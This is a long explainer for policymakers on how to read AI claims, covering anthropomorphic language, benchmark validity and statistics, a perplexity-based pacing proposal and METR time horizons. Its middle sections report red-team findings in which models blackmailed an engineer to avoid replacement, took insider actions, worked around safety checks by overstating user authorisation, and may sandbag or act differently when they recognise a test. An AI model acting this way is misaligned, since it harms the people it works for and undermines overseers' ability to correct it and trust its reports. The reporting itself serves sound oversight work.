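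The older experiment has a clearer result, but it fits the argument less well. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right. People who read the "artist" version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used the system. EPIC expects human-like language to protect developers, but here it increased the responsibility they were given. The two versions differed in much more than their verbs, so verbs alone may not explain the effect.

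An AI system's actions in a story may matter more than the verbs used to describe them. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The story didn't present the developer as a third party to blame. An official who hears about an incident in that form is likely to argue about whether to blame the user or the AI and never consider the company, whatever verbs the report uses.

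Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two health apps, where one product in each pair had a human-like description. Overall, people were no more likely to trust that product. In the first of the two studies, people did trust a product somewhat more when its description said it "knows" or "decides" things, choosing it 54% to 64% of the time, but the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone.

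None of these experiments tested officials, and all measured the effect of a short text, usually within an hour. Hou and colleagues say that years of repeated exposure might have effects that wouldn't show up in a single session, but nobody has tested that.

The wording of a statute can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. LawAI notes that courts in many places read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning. If a law covers systems that "make" important decisions about people, a company could argue that the law doesn't apply to its product because the product only produces a score and a clerk makes the decision. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the text of the law, not on how legislators felt about AI when they passed it. The advice to draft in operational terms is therefore sound even if Hou and colleagues are completely right about readers.

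### Products designed to seem human

A chatbot that has a name, sounds warm and writes "I" may affect people more than an article about it does. Inie and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism "by design", which comes from a system's features, from anthropomorphism "by description", which comes from how people write about it. Policy papers often cite evidence about the two together, but evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other. Brookings says that design features such as realistic voices and named personas can increase perceived human-likeness and trust.

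A large experiment supports only the first half of that. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a first name, wrote informally at varying speeds, expressed warmth and asked follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a factual tone. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

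People rated the first version as more human-like, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. They didn't rate it as more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real incentives in which participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The two versions received practically the same amount. The results varied by country. Human-like features raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one of the human-like versions lowered it in Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, those differences are only suggestive.

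The conversations lasted four or five minutes and were mostly about everyday subjects such as food. A judge can't learn much from them about someone who has confided in a chatbot for months, which is closer to what families allege in the lawsuits against OpenAI. But the study does suggest that a legislator shouldn't assume that a friendlier chatbot always gets more trust, or that a rule that works in one country will work in another.

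In an earlier part of the same research, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when a survey question raised the subject. When people described in their own words what had seemed human about it, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how well the conversation flowed and how fast the replies came. Officials who see alarming polls about how many people think AI is conscious should check how the pollsters asked the question.

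### Treating a model as ordinary software

Someone who avoids all human-like language may make the opposite error of assuming that a model is ordinary software and does only what its makers wrote. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji come close to this. They describe language models as "just programmed in pattern recognition and replication" and say the evidence doesn't support the industry's claim that models can act as agents in a meaningful way. Their conclusion was doubtful in January 2026 and is wrong now. By that summer OpenAI had a model that worked on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. "It predicts the next word" is a fair summary of how pretraining works, but a regulator can't use it to predict what the finished system will do when it meets an obstacle.

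Developers' own reports are the best evidence on that. They describe faults that customers and regulators can hold against the companies, although, as EPIC says, companies may also gain from making their models sound powerful. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers put each model in a simulated company, gave it only harmless business goals, and let it send emails and read sensitive information. They then had the model face either replacement or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to "malicious insider behaviors" when nothing else would work, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*.

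In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes a description of an earlier test of this kind. Emails implied that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 would soon be replaced, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Nobody at Anthropic had instructed it to, but the researchers did design the situation, and a scenario that leaves only a harmful route to the goal can't show how often a model would do harm in normal use.

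Williams and Tobin-Miyaji include a headline about Anthropic's model showing an "Ability to Deceive and Blackmail" among their examples of misleading language. The headline could easily be rewritten to describe what happened: in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 often generated threats to reveal an engineer's affair when emails suggested that the engineer was about to replace it. This version is as alarming as the headline and easier to check. Writing only that the system had produced statistically likely text would leave out the finding, because that is true of everything a language model outputs.

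More recent reports cover real use as well as staged tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a persistent model took unwanted actions in pursuit of its objective, that earlier tests had missed this behaviour, and that the company paused access until it had better safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report from September on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. However, it also reported that the model was unusually good at completing covert side tasks in tests, which is weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor and makes the finding of no deception somewhat less reassuring.

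Models do things their developers did not program, so developers have to search for unexpected behaviour after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI analyses real conversations for failures that no one had thought to test for. An official who thinks of AI as ordinary software would see little reason to require such monitoring. She might also be reassured by a company's statement that it never told its model to deceive anyone, although a model can deceive people without being told to.

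### When the word "goal" is useful

Officials will come across words like "goal" and "deceive" in technical reports. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) used software to search the abstracts of computer science papers for sentences in which "he" or "she" would fit the AI system better than "it". Among papers on large language models, 48% of abstracts had at least one such sentence by December 2024, up from just over 40% in January 2023. Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers rely too much on thinking of AI as human-like, but they also credit this approach with real advances and don't want to abolish it.

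Treating something complicated as an agent with goals is a way to anticipate its behaviour without understanding its workings, as Petersen and Almor explain. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can safely assume that it will defend its king. "Goal" is a useful word for an AI system if the system keeps heading for the same outcome when circumstances change. Testers can check this by blocking the route it normally takes. A simple script would stop with an error message. If the system finds another route, then "it has the goal of finishing the task" predicted its behaviour better than "it follows its instructions", and the controls need to allow for that. This is also why OpenAI now looks at the outcome a whole sequence of actions is working towards, since each step may look acceptable by itself.

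The same approach can help to identify the goal. Anthropic says that its model's workarounds were aimed at completing the user's task and not at "any independent goal". If that's right, the workarounds should mostly disappear when the model can finish the task within the rules. A model with a goal of its own might evade checks even when doing so did nothing for the user. A regulator could ask the company whether it has compared the model's behaviour when the rules allow it to finish the task and when they don't. A model with its own goal would be the more serious problem. In a 2025 study reported by The Decoder, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used the word "scheming" for an AI that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and named strong goal-directedness as one of the conditions for it. The models in that study showed signs of recognising that they were being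 tested, which makes such comparisons harder to trust.

"Grok regrets" does badly by this standard because it suggests that a repeat is less likely, as it would be if a person felt regret. Producing an apology on request doesn't change a model's weights or filters. "Gemini confirmed" suggests that the model looked something up, which it could not do.

Saying that a model pursued a goal doesn't excuse the company that built it. Dogs have goals, and the law still holds owners responsible for bites. In SB 53's reporting rule on "deceptive techniques", the word "deceptive" describes a real kind of behaviour that "malfunction" would miss, and the developer still has the duty to report it. To enforce the rule, the Office of Emergency Services will still have to decide what counts as deceptive, for example when a model gets past a control by making a false statement to staff or to a monitoring system.

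## What benchmark scores can and cannot tell an official

Developers often list scores on a dozen or more benchmarks when they release a model. Testers make many choices in producing each score, and most of those choices can raise or lower it. Officials may still find the scores more solid than developers' written claims, and some laws already refer to benchmarks. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

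### How testers arrive at a score

To run a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, testers give the model each question with some instructions, find the letter it chose in its response, check that letter against an answer key, and report the percentage it got right. For programming tasks, they run the model's code and see whether it passes automatic tests. Testers also decide how to word the instructions, whether the model may search the web, and how many attempts it gets, so two honest teams can get different scores for the same model on the same questions.

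Even a carefully run test may measure the wrong thing. "Construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. High scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams do not show that a model has a doctor's expertise because, as the Oxford Internet Institute points out, passing exams is only a small part of what doctors do. Low construct validity can also make a model look worse than it is. Some tests require the answer to a simple logic puzzle to be written in a complicated format, so a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong loses the mark.

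*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts psychologists' standard methods for checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, known as construct validity, to 56 AI benchmarks. Models that do well on one reasoning test should also do well on others, and their reasoning scores should be less closely related to their scores on tests of unrelated abilities. Comparing unrelated tests is harder with AI models than with people because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so even scores on unrelated tests tend to rise together.

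Contamination is another common problem. Developers collect training data from the internet, where many benchmarks are published, so a model's training data may include the test questions and answers. Testers can check for this by slightly changing the numbers or wording. If a model solves a school maths problem but fails when the numbers change, it has probably memorised patterns. Testers can also write new questions after the model's training has ended, although these will only stay new for a while.

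Answer keys have mistakes too. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020, was for years one of the most quoted benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the best scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If a company reported 98%, an official should suspect that its model had memorised the faulty key. The slowdown in scores after 2023 is also weak evidence about progress in AI, because the models had few points left to gain.

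*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by a team of 42 researchers led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the largest review of these problems. It examined 445 articles that presented benchmarks, drawn from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% of the articles used statistical methods to compare models. About half of the benchmarks were meant to test something abstract, such as harmlessness or reasoning, but their makers didn't define it precisely. These figures describe how researchers build and report benchmarks, so they don't show that half of all scores are wrong. The review covers published academic work, whereas a regulator may be reading about a developer's private tests.

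*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 110 critical studies. It finds many of the same faults, including contamination and weak construct validity, but puts more emphasis on incentives. Developers compete for the top score on well-known tests, so they have a reason to tune their models to those tests. Because the review collected criticisms, it can't show how common each fault is.

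### When a lead is only chance

Suppose that model A gets 160 of 200 questions right (80%) and model B gets 168 (84%). The 200 questions are a sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, and another 200 would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a share p of right answers on n questions, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

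This gives 2.8 percentage points for A and 2.6 for B. We square both, add them and take the square root to get the standard error of the difference, 3.8 points. So B's four-point lead is only about one standard error. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 30% of the time. The testers would need roughly 740 questions before a four-point lead reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

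Testers can compare two models more precisely on the same 200 questions by looking at which ones each model got right. Both models will usually pass the easy questions and fail the hardest, and those questions don't help show which model is better. Suppose 18 questions were ones only B got right and 10 were ones only A got right. B still leads by eight questions, but the standard error of that lead falls to about 2.6 points. The lead is now 1.5 standard errors, which is better evidence but still not strong. An official who sees a ranking can ask for this comparison, and most developers could produce it in minutes.

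Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 94.6% of them correctly. It led the next two models by less than half a percentage point, which is less than one question. The standard error of its score is about 1.6 points, much larger than the lead. All the frontier models scored between 91% and 95%. A minister choosing between them should probably ignore that test and look at cost, security and performance on the ministry's own work.

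Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only random error. If the answer key has mistakes or the questions were in the model's training data, a score based on 10,000 questions will be more precise but still wrong.

### Low scores on dangerous abilities

Many faults in testing make a model look safer than it is. For tests of dangerous abilities, discounting every impressive score because of the faults above could therefore be a worse mistake than accepting them all.

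A system may score low because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a system's best performance. They can improve the instructions, provide tools, allow more time, switch off the filters, or train the model further on similar tasks. An attacker with months to spare may do all of this, so a low score after a few days of basic testing is weak evidence of what the system can do.

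A model that rarely succeeds at a task may still succeed if it can try many times. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. A model may also have a real ability that never shows up in testing. If it fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in 20. So an official can't conclude much from "the model never succeeded" without knowing how many times the testers tried and how hard they worked at it.

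Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. A model could follow the rules in a test and break them in real use, or do badly on purpose when a good result might lead to restrictions. Better elicitation doesn't fully solve this, because a model may recognise a test from its artificial setting. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects such awareness to increase (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). A regulator can ask how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test, and whether its behaviour changed when it did. Finding no mention is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.

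Scores on useful abilities can mislead in both directions as well. A model that scores 95% on a benchmark may be of little use in an office if the office's documents are longer and messier than the test questions. But small gains near the top can matter more than they seem. If a job has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, so a four-point gain more than doubles the number of finished jobs. This is partly why some researchers measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

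### Three questions for a claim about AI

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, offers a simple method for judging claims about an AI system. An official asks what someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes a "criterion", which testers can measure directly, from a "construct", which is abstract. For example, accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. High scores on arithmetic questions are good evidence that a model can be used as a calculator, but very poor evidence that it is intelligent.

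Their main example is GPQA, the larger set of 448 questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. PhD experts get only about 65% right. Salaudeen and colleagues judge three claims that a company might make after a high score:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and the claim stays close to what they ask.
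- The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence. GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, and multiple-choice questions may not capture deeper analysis. Open-ended questions in more fields would help.
- The model has general reasoning abilities that go beyond current human specialisms. GPQA largely fails to support this. A company would have to show that the test covers many kinds of reasoning, that scores agree with other established tests, and that the ability carries over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles.

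The guide lists five kinds of validity for deciding whether a test matches a claim. Besides construct validity, an official can ask whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content validity), agrees with a standard that researchers already trust (criterion validity), holds in other settings (external validity), and takes account of what happens when people act on the results (consequential validity). The guide describes its grades for GPQA as judgements, so another expert might grade the claim about specialised fields more generously.

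The method is good at finding unsupported claims, but an unsupported claim can still be true. The guide, published in September 2025, rightly warned against concluding from Olympiad problems that a model had expert-level mathematical reasoning. Since then, models have proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, which is far better evidence than any exam. An official who had taken "the benchmark doesn't show that it can reason" to mean "it can't reason" would have been badly unprepared for 2026. When a benchmark doesn't support a claim, officials should ask for better evidence and sometimes plan for the possibility that the claim is right.

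Salaudeen and colleagues focus on inflated claims about ability, though they intend the method for claims about risk as well. Suppose a company writes that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and it tested the model with a written quiz on laboratory methods. A low score would be somewhat reassuring, because a model without the knowledge can't pass it on. A high score wouldn't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. To test the claim directly, the company would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

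How often officials misread scores is unclear. The guide blames the gap between tests and claims for "misguided policy decisions", but it doesn't measure how policymakers read benchmark results, and no well-known study seems to have done so. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing officials the same result with either a narrow or a broad claim and counting how often they accept each. They could also show officials a low score on a dangerous ability, with and without the number of attempts. Until someone does this, it is as reasonable to guess that officials ignore scores altogether as that they take them at face value.

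### From SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the main test of AI programming. Its tasks are real problems reported in open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises these reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

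The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, but they don't cancel out. Tests that reject correct solutions often do so because they accept only one particular fix. A model trained on the original fix is more likely to reproduce it exactly. The benchmark can then reward memory over skill, and a ranking based on it may favour whichever company's training data included more of the answers. Mentat reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, but an official can't tell how much of that score reflects programming skill.

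OpenAI also helped create SWE-bench Verified, which makes its criticism more credible, although a company may find it easier to drop a test once its rivals do equally well on it. Officials who had written a SWE-bench score into a procurement rule would have had to amend it. A rule that names the ability to be tested and lets an expert body choose the current test would probably last longer.

Newer benchmarks try to measure something closer to useful work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* to test whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's change to its code. They work at Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin. More than 20 experienced maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what would make a change acceptable. The code has to work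 correctly, follow the project's style, come with good tests and leave unrelated parts alone.

Some requirements are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. One that passes them all gets a score based on a weighted list of further criteria. Judging style is more subjective than running a test, so a researcher at Cognition reviewed every task by hand. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, meaning it passes bad solutions much less often.

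Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has harder tasks from more projects, including security fixes and work to make programs faster. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions written for the benchmark change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. The same six AI models scored as follows:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
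| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1, fewer than eight points separate the best model from the worst. On version 2.0, the gap is almost 22 points, and SWE-2 drops from third place to last. None of the models got worse, but an official who compared scores without checking the version might think they had. An official who saw only the older scores might have concluded that the six models were almost interchangeable. The scores alone don't show why some models fell much further than others. Those models may perform poorly on larger tasks, or their developers may have tuned them to the kind of task in the older version.

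Two very different models could score 45.5%. One could fail the blockers on half the tasks and meet 91% of the weighted criteria on the rest, while the other could pass every blocker and do a mediocre job throughout. The score therefore doesn't show that AI can do less than half of a programmer's work. An employer would want to treat those two models very differently, and would also want to know how skilled programmers score on their first attempt. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition says that programming by AI agents "remains far from solved", and its benchmark results support that for work of this difficulty and standard. But plenty of software, both valuable and harmful, never has to satisfy a maintainer's preferences about how code is written.

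### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed using a different kind of score to decide when AI developers should hold back. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Legislators may soon have to decide whether to write something like it into law.

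Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each fragment of a text (a "token", usually a word or part of one), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers look up the probability pᵢ that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25%. The log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.73, and the perplexity is about 2.1, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because pretraining consists of reducing it.

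Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI systems can do comes from this ability to predict, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when it reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

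Perplexity avoids several of the faults described above. A company can measure it on unpublished text, which makes contamination less likely. Nobody has to write an answer key, and a base model hasn't yet had the later training that might teach it to behave differently in a test. Perplexity also has some advantage over legal thresholds based on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

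Pretraining loss is much weaker as a basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures for OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

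Those examples come from a period that suits Kaplan's argument. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after the base model was built, and its pretraining has improved quickly since. Loss may therefore track ability better now than it did then. But if developers agreed to limit pretraining, they would have a strong reason to put their effort into reinforcement learning, and loss would probably become a less reliable guide to ability again. Kaplan adds that this shift could itself be dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents in which models did things people had not intended.

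Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. It fits a line to 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's combined ability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. So a limit might at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be 35% to 75% of what it would otherwise be. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly to the leading companies, especially if a limit changed how they worked. Still, it's a better guide than two pairs of models, and halving the speed of progress would be a large effect.

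Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise (the sum of the −ln pᵢ) of 104. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 180 has a log-perplexity of 0.58 and looks much closer to a limit of 0.5. A limit that ignores this difference would therefore restrict Anthropic more, which an official should bear in mind when reading either company. Testers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

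Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives the letter zero probability, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. A limit might also let unused improvements in training methods pile up, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, since the companies could start with an imperfect standard and amend it.

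*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Officials can use the three questions to see what is wrong with this comparison. The claim that matters to the public is that a finished AI system is still safe to monitor, but the test measures how well an unfinished model predicts OpenAI's code. The two are related, but models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do after further training. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

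Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training methods and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden. A government that adopted a perplexity limit would need to hire such auditors or pay independent ones, because an official with only the published number could not tell whether a model was weak or its abilities had been hidden.

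## Reading the pace of AI progress: growth curves and forecast records

A benchmark score describes a model on the day of the test, but a law that relies on it may not take effect for another two years. Legislators therefore need some idea of how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

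### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's calculations up to spring 2026 used about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and averages their successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task:

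chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has an h of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. At a success rate of 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is 8 hours. At 80%, the bracket equals 0.25, and applying the exponent gives about 0.1, so the horizon is 48 minutes. The curve predicts that the agent will finish 78% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 24-hour tasks.

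The example is close to a real case. In March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over an hour for 80%. If two newspapers each reported a different one of these figures, both would be accurate, but their readers would get very different ideas of the same model. An official who sees a time horizon without a success rate should ask which success rate it is based on.

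Even 80% reliability is far too low for many public services. The formula gives the agent in the example a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on. To measure 99% reliability, METR would need roughly 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost none of them faulty.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors listed the ways people misread it in a post for METR. An eight-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, but people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. How long an agent keeps running is a separate question that matters to a regulator who wants people to check on the agent.

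METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals hired for the comparison have as little background on each task as the AI, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, which most office work lacks.

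Horizons differ between kinds of work. The METR author reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually than for software tasks. He put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A minister who reads that AI has an eight-hour horizon can't conclude much about the work of nurses or housing officers.

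Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agency that knew which tasks fell into the first group could delegate those safely. If it didn't know, it would often waste money by running the agent again after a failure.

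METR uses "long task" to mean work in which each step depends on what came before, such as fixing a complicated program when every repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

### How large the errors are

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

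The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A METR researcher who checked such estimates found that about 80% fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as eight hours might take two.

The researcher's other checks on Claude Opus 4.6 show how easily a single figure can change. When he counted only METR's private tasks, the model's horizon dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and a handful of research tasks that suited the model accounted for nearly all of the difference. He also changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer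 affected the fitted curve.

An official can't correct for these problems just by lowering the figures, because some corrections raise them. The METR researcher estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who had attempted the tasks and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

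The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every figure is twice as high as it should be, the line on the chart is too high but has the same slope. But METR may have given its hardest tasks to stronger professionals, which would affect the slope too. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

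Even a correct slope may not mean that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

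### The latest estimates

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days, by METR's calculation). Growth has sped up since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities at work that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.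 The update includes much longer tasks than before, but METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them, so the horizon should not be stated more precisely than "about a week".

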